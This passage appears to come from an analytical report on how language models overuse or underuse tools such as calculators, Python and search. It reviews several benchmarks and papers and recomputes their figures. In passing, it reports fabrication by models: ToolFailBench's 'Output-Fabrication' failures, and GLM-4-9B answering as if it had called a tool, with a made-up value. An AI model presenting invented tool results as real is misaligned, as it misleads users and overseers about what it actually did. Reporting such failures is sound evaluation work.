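For current models, much of the public evidence comes from launch announcements and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests. These often label a score "with tools" or "no tools", but measuring the difference tools make requires both scores for the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, reports Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, only with tools, with scores of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It reports ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of computer use, only without tools. None of its results tables gives both scores for the same test, and none includes the number of tool calls. Each score is also the model's best at any effort setting, so scores in the same row may come from different amounts of reasoning.

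Two Anthropic models from the first half of 2026 have scores on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a comment in Hacker News' *System Card* thread that quotes the June card. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*.

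The "with tools" setup for Mythos Preview included more than tools. The model could search the web, fetch pages and run code, but it could also compact its context every 50,000 tokens and continue up to 3 million in total, so part of the 7.9-point gain may come from having more tokens to work with. Two other measures lowered the score. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, and it counted an answer as wrong if a review confirmed that the model had looked it up in such a source. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 listed the exam under "agentic search", which fits a test run this way.

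Tools raised the score by 7.9 points for Mythos Preview and by 5.5 points for Mythos 5. The gain is smaller because Mythos 5 answers more questions correctly without tools. Its score with tools is practically the same, so the smaller gain does not mean that it is worse at using them. On 2,500 questions, 5.5 points is a net gain of about 138 correct answers, but the two scores do not show how many questions the model answered correctly without tools and incorrectly with them.

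Without call counts, a reader also cannot tell whether a model searched on all 2,500 questions or on 300 of them. The missing counts affect comparisons between laboratories too. Astra trails Fable 5.1 by nearly eight points on the exam with tools. The difference may come from less stored knowledge, fewer searches or poorer use of the results, and each would need a different fix.

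## How to decide which calls were unnecessary

To count unnecessary calls, an experimenter has to label each question by whether a given model needs a tool to answer it. The two main ways to do this are to run the model without tools and see which questions it gets right, or to write questions that plainly need no tool and count every call on them as unnecessary.

### Labels from the model's own answers

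Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, ran each question once without tools and once with them. They call α the share of questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. Their overuse rate is

O = αβ,

which is the share of all questions on which the model made a call it did not need. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions alone and calls a tool on 20 of those 80, then α is 0.8, β is 0.25 and the overuse rate is 0.2.

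They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on the GSM8K maths problems. In the runs with tools, they let the models execute Python code and prompted them to use tools only when necessary. The overuse rate was 66.20% for Llama and 30.25% for Mistral.

Llama's overuse rate is more than twice Mistral's, and much of the difference comes from α, the share of problems each model solved without tools. That share was 82.26% for Llama and only 50.57% for Mistral, so Mistral's overuse rate could not have exceeded 50.57% even if it had called a tool on every problem it could solve. Dividing each overuse rate by α gives a β of about 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. Mistral still used tools on a smaller share of the problems it could solve without them, but the gap is narrower, and it made more calls per question than Llama (3.56 against 2.53). A model that could solve no problems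 without tools would have an overuse rate of zero however often it called them. β is therefore better for comparing how two models behave, while the overuse rate, αβ, is more useful for estimating how much of a workload involves unneeded calls.

Qian and colleagues also tested XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on OpenAI's GPT models. They had GPT-4o answer the GSM8K test questions without tools, then gave the agents a random 50 of the questions it got right, with an instruction to use tools only if necessary. Ideally, neither agent would have used any tools. AgentGPT used its code tool 16 times. XAgent used code 7 times, its file system 35 times and its user interface twice.

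Most of XAgent's tool use had little to do with whether the model could do the maths. In one example, it saved results to an unrequested file. A developer could probably stop this by changing the agent's instructions, whereas a model that runs code because it cannot judge its own arithmetic would be harder to fix. Both agents took about ten times as long as GPT alone, but they may have spent some of that time planning rather than calling tools.

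### Ten correct answers out of ten

A model can get a question right once by luck, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary for a question only if the model answered correctly all ten times, and as necessary otherwise. They then ran each question once with a tool available and recorded whether the model called it.

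The four models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They answered 4,000 arithmetic questions with a calculator available. The questions ranged from sums such as 21 + 59 to products such as 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 single-digit numbers. With a search tool available, the models also answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Here are the arithmetic results for Qwen3-8B.

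| | Called the calculator | Did not call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed it | 438 | 140 | 578 |
| Did not need it | 1,526 | 1,896 | 3,422 |
| Total | 1,964 | 2,036 | 4,000 |

The model made an unneeded call on 1,526 questions. Whether that is a lot depends on the denominator:

- It is 38.2% of all 4,000 questions. This is αβ, with a stricter rule for what the model can answer alone.
- It is 44.6% of the 3,422 questions on which the model did not need the calculator. This is β.
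- It is 77.7% of the 1,964 questions on which the model called.

A study could report any of these as the overuse rate, so it needs to give the denominator. The 77.7% depends most on the choice of questions. It would be zero on a test containing only questions the model could not answer reliably without tools, however often the model called them.

Cheng and colleagues add up unneeded calls and missing ones and call the total a mismatch. For Qwen3-8B, the total is 1,526 + 140 = 1,666, or 41.7% of the arithmetic questions. Among the four models, the lowest mismatch on arithmetic was 26.5% and the highest 54.0%. On TruthfulQA, the models were closer together, between 30.8% and 41.8%. The next table gives the arithmetic results in percent, with the middle three columns calculated from the published counts.

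| Model | Questions needing the calculator | Call rate | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9 | 18.4 | 30.3 | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 14.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1 | 28.2 | 25.2 | 31.3 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator almost equally often, on 18.4% and 18.9% of questions, but their mismatch rates, which count both unneeded calls and missed ones, differed by 12 points. Llama made fewer unneeded calls than Qwen (335 against 481) but missed more needed ones (1,204 against 581).

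The difference arose mostly because Llama needed help about twice as often as Qwen3-4B, not because it was much worse at choosing when to call. The two models called on similar shares of the questions they needed help with, and on similar shares of the others. If Qwen3-4B had kept the same two calling rates but needed the calculator as often as Llama did, its mismatch would have been 37.3%, which accounts for nearly 11 of the 12 points. Llama-3.2-3B did choose badly, calling the calculator more often on questions it could reliably answer alone than on questions it could not.

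A mismatch rate also needs a baseline, such as a model that never calls a tool. That model would make no unneeded calls, so its mismatch rate would equal the share of questions on which it needed a tool. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, that share is 14.5%, far below the model's actual mismatch rate of 41.7%. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, all except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, never calling a tool would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's own choices. This is partly because the mismatch rate counts an unneeded calculator call and a missing one equally, though few users would consider them equally bad.

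Whether a model made more unneeded calls or missed more needed ones also depended on the task. Qwen3-8B made about eleven times as many unneeded calls as missed ones on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA it made 108 unneeded calls and missed 146. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with more missed calls on arithmetic and more unneeded calls on TruthfulQA. A developer who reads "Qwen3-8B overuses tools" and adds a prompt to discourage calls might therefore make its factual answers worse, though a search would not necessarily help with a question that the model cannot reliably answer alone.

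### Why not ask the model?

Running each question ten times takes a lot of compute, and asking the model whether it needs a tool would take much less. Cheng and colleagues had each model reply yes or no before it answered, and compared the replies with the labels from the ten runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the four models scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B replied that it did not need to search for any of the 817 TruthfulQA questions.

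Asking the models whether they needed a tool also changed the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure. After answering yes or no, Qwen3-8B changed whether it called the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic questions. Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need to search for any of the TruthfulQA questions, and then made no searches. An evaluation that asks models whether they need tools may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave when a user just asks a question.

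The models' internal activations were a better guide. Cheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the need labels from the numbers inside the network just before it starts to answer. On questions not used in training, they forced a call when the probe predicted that the model needed a tool and blocked calls otherwise. The mismatch on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama.

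For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, blocking every call would also have achieved most of that improvement, reducing the mismatch to about 14.5%. The Llama result is more impressive, because blocking every call would have left its mismatch at around 41%. The experiment measured mismatches, not accuracy, so it does not show whether users would have got better answers.

The probe results suggest that the labels are not mostly noise, since no classifier could predict noise on new questions. On arithmetic, though, the probe may be detecting little more than how long and complicated the sum is. Cheng and colleagues found that the signal was weaker on TruthfulQA, where the wording of a question gives few clues to its difficulty.

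Cheng and colleagues also argue that the models often know they need a tool but fail to act on it, because most of the mismatches came on questions where the probe had predicted the label correctly. This reading is plausible, but the probe was trained on the answers. Its accuracy shows that the network contains information about whether a tool is needed, but not that the model has anything like a belief that it then ignores. Cheng and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

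### Questions written to need no tool

An experimenter can avoid the repeated runs by writing questions that any competent model should answer directly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 250 such control tasks and 750 tasks that require a tool, spread evenly over finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. One control task is to explain how dollar-cost averaging (investing a fixed sum at regular intervals) works. The model can call nine finance tools, including ones for share quotes, company filings and exchange rates, but needs none of them.

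In the tasks that require a tool, the tool is a mock-up that returns a value different from the one a model probably remembers. If a model reports the remembered value, the experimenter can tell that it did not use the result. Soni sorts the failures into four groups:

- Tool-Skip, in which the model makes no valid call on a task that requires one;
- Result-Ignore, in which it makes the call but does not use what came back;
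- Output-Fabrication, in which it makes the call and adds invented data to the result;
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use, in which it makes a call on a control task.

Nineteen models completed the test. Grok 4.3 did best on the tasks that require a tool, avoiding all of these failures in 86.33% of them. On the control tasks, 17 of the 19 models called a tool at most 1.61% of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B did so 77.73% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 98.39%. Qwen2.5-72B, about the same size as the larger Llama, made no unnecessary calls. Size alone therefore cannot explain the behaviour, and Soni suggests that the models' training is responsible.

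The paper also reports this comparison as an 89-point accuracy gap on the control tasks, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.00% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 8.91%. Most of the gap comes from Llama's calls, because the scoring counts any control task with a call as a failure, whatever the model goes on to write. It is less clear whether Llama could have answered the questions. It made no call on about 22% of the control tasks, and the scorers marked only two-fifths of those answers correct. Llama may have found some of the questions hard, or it may have written its answers in a form that the scorers did not accept. Running the control tasks without tools would have separated these explanations, but Soni did not do this.

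The near-perfect results of the other 17 models may partly reflect the finance prompt, which explains when not to call a tool. It lists typical openings of conceptual questions, such as "Explain X", and says that a tool call for such a question "wastes the user's time". This instruction closely matched the control tasks, and without it the models might have called tools more often. It also makes the Llama result look worse, since those models called tools despite being told not to.

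Control tasks also need to be paired with tasks that require a tool, because a model that never calls a tool will pass every control task. Soni left two models out of the main ranking because they made no valid calls on any of the 750 tasks that required one. One of these, GLM-4-9B, sometimes answered as if it had used a tool, naming the tool and giving a plausible but made-up value.

### Tools that do not fit the question

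The best-known test with designed labels is the irrelevance test in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe as a de facto standard for evaluating tool calls. The model gets a request and one or more tools that do not fit it, and passes if it makes no call. One item asks for the area of a triangle and offers a function that calculates body mass index. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 240 items of this kind and another 884 in a "live" set, which draws on user requests.

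Zeng and colleagues' averages of 80.2% for leading models and 62.5% for open-source models come from this test. In about one case in five, leading models called a tool that could not help, and open-source models did so in more than one in three.

These failures are irrelevant calls rather than redundant ones, because the tool offered does not fit the question. A model could answer many of the questions alone, like the one about the triangle, but not all of them. One asks about the current air quality in Los Angeles and offers a function that calculates plant biomass. The model cannot know the answer, but it should still make no call. A model passes if it says that the tool does not fit or if it answers the question itself. The test does not check whether those answers are right, so a model can score 100% even if they are wrong.

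Calls in this test usually seem to happen when the tool looks like it might fit the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined the errors of three fine-tuned models on the 240 items and found 17, 11 and 6 wrong calls. In every case, the tool's name or inputs overlapped with the request. For example, one model called a function named lawsuit_search when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

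An experiment in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its developers trained a small model to decline when the tool it needed was missing. This did not help on the irrelevance test, and the share of correct refusals on the live items fell from 74.4% to 66.4%. The training examples had taught the model to notice that a tool was absent, but the leaderboard always offers one with a plausible name. Adding training examples with tools that almost fitted raised correct refusals from 75.0% to 89.6%. That was about the original model's level before any of this training, so the added examples mostly reversed the harm done by fine-tuning.

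Choosing the right tool and recognizing that no tool is suitable seem to be separate skills. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a system picked the correct function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions, but was right about whether any function applied in only 52 of 100 cases. When it made a wrong call, its average confidence was 0.778, so even a fairly strict confidence threshold would have let many of them through. A benchmark that always includes a suitable tool would not have revealed this problem.

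Developers can improve the irrelevance score through training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents a family of open models, added tool definitions to training conversations that contain no tool calls. The smaller model's irrelevance score was nearly double its predecessor's, but the paper does not separate the effect of this change from the effects of others.

Designed labels can also be wrong. One item in the irrelevance test asks how much energy it takes to warm 3 kg of water by 4°C, and offers a function that uses a substance's specific heat to calculate the energy needed to warm it. The user does not give the specific heat of water, and the answer key counts a call as a mistake, but many models know the value and could supply it themselves.

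### What each kind of label gets wrong

The main problem with designed labels is that they are the same for every model. Of Cheng and colleagues' 4,000 arithmetic questions, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 578 and Llama-3.2-3B for 2,085. The two models therefore need different labels on at least 1,507 questions, and a single answer key would be wrong for one model on each of those. Test writers can avoid this by choosing questions so easy, or tools so unsuitable, that no model should call. But such a test leaves out less obvious cases, such as the product of two three-digit numbers, where most of the hard decisions are.

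Labels based on a model's own runs adapt to that model, but they also depend on chance and on the rule for deciding when the model could have answered without a tool. The table compares the rules in three studies by showing the percentage chance that each would mark a question as not needing a tool, assuming that the runs are independent.

| Model's chance of answering correctly alone | Qian and colleagues: right in the only run | Zeng and colleagues: right in at least 4 of 8 runs | Cheng and colleagues: right in 10 of 10 runs |
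|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 64 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 80 | 99 | 11 |
| 95% | 95 | over 99.9 | 60 |

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time without a tool. If it calls a tool on that question, Zeng and colleagues would almost certainly count the call as unnecessary, while Cheng and colleagues would probably count it as needed. More runs would not settle this, because the two rules require different levels of reliability before a call counts as unnecessary. An 80% success rate is too low for arithmetic in an invoice but may be enough for a pub quiz.

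Chance affects labels most for questions near a rule's threshold. Under the rule of ten out of ten, a question that the model gets right 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of being marked as needing a tool. Because the rule is strict, its errors tend to be of this kind. Cheng and colleagues therefore probably understate overuse, and some of the missing calls they count are on questions that the model nearly always gets right. The number of runs also changes the labels. With a single run, as in the test by Qian and colleagues, errors go both ways, since the model can guess a hard answer correctly or slip on a question it normally finds easy.

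How often a model makes unnecessary calls depends on the test, and this would be true even if every call were labelled perfectly. On questions that it did not need a tool for, Llama-3.1-8B called one about 80% of the time on GSM8K with a Python tool, 14% on plain arithmetic with a calculator, and 98% on ToolFailBench's control tasks. The labelling rules differed between tests, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide spread. The tools, prompts and questions differed as well, so a developer who wants to know how often a model makes unnecessary calls in a particular product has to measure it with that product's own tools and prompt.

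Labelling 4,000 questions with ten runs each takes 40,000 runs, which must be repeated for every new model. Control questions are written only once, and each model then needs one run per question, although a public set may end up in the training data of later models. An experimenter can also combine the two methods by running the control questions without tools to check them. Ten such runs for each of the 250 control tasks in ToolFailBench would take 2,500 short runs per model, enough to find out how many of those tasks Llama-3.1-70B can reliably answer without tools.

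## A study that reports accuracy and call frequency on easy and hard questions

The rule of four correct runs out of eight comes from a test of 16 models by Zeng and colleagues. They used it to sort questions into easy and hard for each model, then reported accuracy and call frequency separately for each group. These figures show whether a model calls a tool more often on hard questions and whether it answers them more accurately with the tool.

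### How the test works

A question that fails the four-out-of-eight rule counts as complex for that model. After the eight runs without tools, the model attempts every question eight more times with the option of running code in a Python interpreter. Zeng and colleagues report avg@8 for both sets of runs and the mean number of tool calls per question in the second set.

Of the 1,319 GSM8K maths problems, 1,260 counted as simple for GPT-5.2 and 1,092 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Two models' scores on simple questions therefore cover somewhat different questions, so the results compare each model with itself.

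The models form three groups. Six are what Zeng and colleagues call frontier models, although one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the smallest in its family. Four are open models, including SimpleTIR-7B and ReTool-32B, whose developers trained them to solve problems with Python by rewarding correct final answers. The other six are general-purpose open models from the Qwen and Llama families.

None of the 16 is among today's leading models. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025. Haiku 4.5, released two months earlier, ranks 109th of 240 models on Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

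The test also covers only mathematics, with Python as the only tool. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to search engines and other tools. A test with search might find fewer redundant calls, because a search engine can supply facts the model never learned, while Python mostly does work the model could attempt itself.

### Results on school maths

The table gives results for six of the models on GSM8K, followed by the averages for the three groups. Accuracy is in percent.

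| Model | Simple: correct, no tool | Simple: correct, Python available | Simple: calls per question | Complex: correct, no tool | Complex: correct, Python available | Complex: calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.28 | 95.01 | 0.10 | 11.22 | 17.03 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.97 | 86.48 | 0.86 | 11.91 | 62.86 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.44 | 79.66 | 0.68 | 16.92 | 52.84 | 0.69 |
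| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.86 | 96.93 | 1.20 | 19.26 | 52.74 | 1.83 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.08 | 91.79 | 3.09 | 12.99 | 12.24 | 2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.58 | 39.43 | 0.70 | 23.23 | 8.87 | 0.58 |
| Average, 6 frontier models | 93.20 | 86.40 | 0.53 | 16.42 | 45.97 | 0.58 |
| Average, 4 models trained to use Python | 93.21 | 89.92 | 1.42 | 18.34 | 29.09 | 1.57 |
| Average, 6 other open models | 95.75 | 81.27 | 0.86 | 14.08 | 15.58 | 0.93 |

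The more accurately a model answers simple questions without the tool, the safer it is to treat its calls on them as redundant. Gemini 3 Pro answers 97.97% of its simple questions correctly on its own, so nearly all of its calls on them are redundant. It makes 0.86 calls per simple question, and its accuracy falls by 11.49 points when Python is available. On complex questions, its accuracy rises by 50.95 points with Python, and it makes almost the same number of calls per question. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the model benefits from Python on complex questions but doesn't reserve it for those questions.

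With Python available, Gemini gained the equivalent of about 100 correct answers on its 196 complex questions and lost about 129 on its 1,123 simple ones. These changes mostly cancelled out in its accuracy on the whole test, which fell only from 85.2% to 83.0%.

ReTool-32B makes about three calls per question, whether the question is simple or complex. Having Python lowers its accuracy by 6.29 points on simple questions and doesn't raise it on complex ones. Choosing better when to call would avoid many of these calls, but there is no sign that the remaining ones would improve accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B is much less accurate on both kinds of question when it has Python, so a developer would do better to withhold the tool, at least in this harness.

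GPT-5.2 calls the tool an average of only 0.20 times per complex question, twice its rate on simple ones. That looks like underuse, since it answers complex questions correctly in only 11.22% of runs without the tool. However, only 59 questions were complex for GPT-5.2, and roughly 5% of GSM8K problems (about 66 of 1,319) contain errors such as a wrong reference answer. Many of the questions that a strong model fails may therefore be faulty, and running code would not help with those.

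SimpleTIR-7B is the main exception to the losses on simple questions. With Python, its accuracy rises by 7.07 points on simple questions and 33.48 on complex ones, and it makes about 50% more calls on the complex ones. Its developers filtered out training attempts with unproductive turns, which Zeng and colleagues think discouraged useless calls. The model still makes more than one call per simple question, but some of those calls probably corrected mistakes, since it got about 10% of the simple runs wrong without Python.

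When Python was available, accuracy on simple questions fell for 14 of the 16 models. It rose for SimpleTIR-7B and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained 1.86 points. On complex questions, accuracy rose for 13 models and fell for ReTool-32B and the two Llama models. Part of both changes may come from how the questions were sorted, since some count as simple or complex only because of luck in the first eight runs.

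Calls increased much less on complex questions than one would expect if models called tools mainly when a question required them. The group averages are only 0.05 to 0.15 calls higher on complex questions than on simple ones, and five models made fewer calls. A few models increased their calls more, such as Qwen3-8B, which went from 0.56 calls per question to 0.92.

The group averages also depend heavily on a few models. The 14.48-point fall for the general-purpose open models comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 27.71 and 49.15 points. The four Qwen models in the group lost 2.5 points on average. Zeng and colleagues' main figure of 0.93 unnecessary calls per simple question matches the mean of the three group averages, which gives the group of four models as much weight as each group of six. The mean over the 16 models is 0.87. The median is lower, at 0.78, because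 ReTool-32B alone makes more than three unnecessary calls per question.

### Wrong answers that may not be wrong

Only 360 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems were simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, about a third as many as for Llama-3.2-3B. Combining its scores on simple and complex questions gives an accuracy of 36.4% without tools, which is hard to reconcile with other tests of the same model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) ran Haiku 4.5 once on each of the same problems in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a study of text compression, and the model got 90.3% right. Epoch AI reports a score of 96% for it on MATH Level 5, a set of much harder competition problems.

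The most likely explanation is that many of Haiku's answers were right but in a format the scorer did not recognise, or that requests to the model failed and were counted as wrong answers. This is an inference from the scores, but the results with Python support it. On complex questions, Haiku's accuracy rose from 23.38% without tools to 68.54% with Python, although it made only 0.33 calls per question, so at most 33% of the runs with Python included a call. Even if all of those were correct, at least 53% of the runs without a call must have been correct too. That is more than twice the accuracy without tools, and running code cannot explain the difference because the model ran none in those runs.

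GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, shows the same pattern. Its accuracy on complex questions rose from 26.10% to 54.50% with 0.10 calls per question, so by the same reasoning at least 49% of its runs without a call were correct. Luck in the sorting could explain some of this, but probably not a near doubling from 26.10% in runs without a call.

The problem may extend to other models in the frontier group. Gemini 3 Pro had 196 complex questions and DeepSeek-R1 had 182, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, had 85. The four frontier models with more than 100 complex questions gained between 28 and 51 points on them when Python was available. The other two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, had 59 and 43 complex questions and gained only 5.81 and 11.05 points. The group's average gain of 29.55 points therefore probably overstates how much Python helped, and Gemini may be worse at using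 Python on hard questions than its row suggests.

### Results on competition maths

GSM8K is easy for most of these models, so Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The number of questions in each group, simple or complex, matters more here because some groups are very small.

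| Model | Simple questions | Correct, no tool → Python available | Calls per question | Complex questions | Correct, no tool → Python available | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 99.75 → 52.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 88.16 → 71.05 | 1.92 | 22 | 23.86 → 39.20 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 | 95.25 → 73.75 | 3.12 | 10 | 5.00 → 51.25 | 5.50 |
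| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 90.38 → 66.35 | 0.13 | 38 | 8.55 → 12.83 | 0.25 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 10 | 72.50 → 87.50 | 2.38 | 50 | 2.50 → 26.50 | 5.18 |
| ReTool-32B | 10 | 84.45 → 80.21 | 2.15 | 50 | 4.22 → 23.78 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 74.24 → 75.00 | 1.83 | 27 | 10.19 → 17.13 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 83.33 → 20.83 | 1.92 | 57 | 1.75 → 0.66 | 1.17 |

Some models made considerably more calls on the complex questions. SimpleTIR-7B went from 2.38 to 5.18 calls per question, and Gemini from 1.92 to 3.76. The average rose from 1.22 to 1.81 for the six frontier models but fell from 1.32 to 1.01 for the general-purpose open models. The finding that calls hardly depend on difficulty is therefore much stronger for GSM8K than for AIME.

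The frontier models lost an average of 24.03 points on simple questions, more than they lost on GSM8K. GPT-5.2 had the most striking loss. On the 50 simple questions, it got 399 of 400 runs right without a tool and 209 of 400 with Python available.

The 399 is believable, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a score of 100% on AIME 2025 without tools at the highest reasoning setting. The claim that access to Python itself makes the model fail half the time is less believable. Two other models improved with tools in their developers' own tests. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 without tools and 100.0% with code execution, and according to The Decoder, Haiku 4.5 went from 80.7% to 96.3%. In Zeng and colleagues' test, both models lost more than 17 points on the simple AIME questions.

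The comparison is rough because the developers reported scores for a whole exam and used their own harnesses and settings, but it suggests that the losses depend on the setup. A harness could cut off a long solution or fail to find the final answer after a tool call. A developer would need to read some of GPT-5.2's at least 190 newly wrong runs before concluding that the model should not have Python.

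Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses on simple questions to calls adding text to the context without adding useful information. That cannot fully explain DeepSeek-R1's loss. The model made 0.13 calls per simple AIME question, so at most 13% of its runs contained a call, yet its accuracy fell by 24.03 points. At least 11 of those points must come from runs with no call. As in the tests by Paturi and colleagues, offering the model a tool seems to have changed its answers even when it did not use the tool.

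Small subsets make other AIME averages unreliable. The four models trained to use Python gained 13.46 points on average on simple questions, but they had only 25 simple questions between them. ReTool-7B had one and ZeroTIR-7B had four. Because the average gives each model equal weight, ReTool-7B's single question accounts for more than half of the group's gain. Zeng and colleagues call the gains for both models statistically insignificant.

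The figures also contain errors or omissions. With eight runs on one question, ReTool-7B's accuracy without tools has to be a multiple of 12.5%, but the published figure is 56.93%. Gemini's two scores on simple questions fit 152 runs, but eight runs on each of 28 questions would give 224. Zeng and colleagues say they removed a small number of cases in which API access failed. The subsets for GPT-5.2, Gemini, Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 add up to 54, 50, 59 and 51 questions instead of 60 each, so 26 are missing in total. If requests failed more often on questions that needed long solutions, removing them would have made the remaining set easier.

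### Sorting questions by 1,024 runs

Splitting questions into two groups cannot show at what level of ability a tool stops helping. In a second analysis, Zeng and colleagues had models answer each GSM8K and AIME question 1,024 times without tools, or about 1.4 million runs per model for the full 1,379 questions. They sorted the questions into 11 bins by average accuracy over those runs (avg@1024) and compared that score with accuracy over eight runs with Python available.

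They also measured how much the model's answers varied. If p(y) is the share of the 1,024 runs that gave the answer y, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum is over all the different answers. It is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if two answers come up equally often. A model that always makes the same mistake also has an entropy of 0, so low entropy means consistent answers but not necessarily correct ones.

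For more than half of the questions, the three models in the main analysis had an avg@1024 above 0.9. Python helped most on questions that a model sometimes got right, but usually did not:

- For Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B, the largest gains came where avg@1024 was between 0.2 and 0.4.
- For Gemini 3 Pro, they came between about 0.1 and 0.3.
- Qwen3-8B started to do worse with Python at an avg@1024 of about 0.8, and ReTool-32B at about 0.9.
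- Qwen2.5-32B, one of five further models, gained up to about 0.7 and lost above it.
- Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B did worse with Python at every level.

Some loss of accuracy is to be expected on the easiest questions. If a model already gets a question right 98% of the time, a tool can add at most two percentage points, while a bad call or a formatting mistake can lower accuracy by far more. The level of difficulty at which gains turn into losses is more informative, because it suggests which questions the model should answer without tools. That level is only approximate, since few questions fall in the middle bins. For Qwen2.5-32B, the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 held at most five questions, and Zeng and colleagues attribute an odd dip in the model's accuracy to this small number.

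The number of calls did not fall consistently as avg@1024 rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question in the highest region, which Zeng and colleagues describe as above 0.8 in one place and above 0.9 in another. Qwen3-8B and Gemini often made no call on questions they nearly always got wrong.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know, and call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion". The call counts show that how often the models call tools does not match their ability, but a model could also call Python because training rewarded it for solving maths problems with code. Its estimate of its own ability might then have little to do with the decision. Zeng and colleagues reduced the calls with further training, but this does not establish why the models made them.

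The study also treats any question with an avg@1024 above 0 as within a model's ability. This is too generous for AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked answers at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries, so a single correct run is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

### Two call counts for the same model

Zeng and colleagues report two sets of GSM8K results for Qwen3-8B that do not match. In the first, the model made 0.56 calls per simple question and got 97.60% of those runs right. With the 45 complex questions included, it made 0.57 calls per question and had 94.6% accuracy on the whole test. In a later comparison of models before and after further training, Qwen3-8B scored 86.13% before that training and took 2.2 tool-call turns per question.

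The different units cannot explain this, because a model cannot take more turns than it makes calls. Nor can the mix of questions. Qwen3-8B got its simple GSM8K questions right in 99.22% of no-tool runs, so nearly all of those questions should fall in the highest region of the 1,024-run analysis, where it supposedly makes about four times as many calls.

Other models have similar discrepancies. Qwen2.5-7B's results on simple and complex questions combine to 87.5% accuracy with about one call per question, but in the later comparison it scores 60.71% with 1.5 turns. This discrepancy may also explain why Python makes Qwen2.5-7B worse at every level in the 1,024-run analysis, although the model gained 14.12 points on complex GSM8K questions in the earlier results.

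The most likely cause is a change of prompt, harness or settings between the experiments. If so, Qwen3-8B makes about half a call on an easy maths problem in one setup and more than two in another, and this difference is larger than the one between simple and complex questions in either the GSM8K or the AIME results. A developer who wants the model to make fewer calls might therefore compare prompts and harnesses before training it further.

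## What averages over repeated runs hide

Zeng and colleagues averaged each score over eight runs per question, which makes their scores steadier than scores from single runs. But an average can look more precise than it is, and if researchers also use the same runs to sort the questions, the average can show a gain or loss where nothing has changed.

### How precise an average is

Suppose a model answers 30 questions eight times each. Its average accuracy would change a little if the experimenter repeated the runs. It would also change with 30 other questions of the same kind, because some would be harder. More runs per question reduce the variation between runs, but not the variation due to the choice of questions.

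Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average accuracy is

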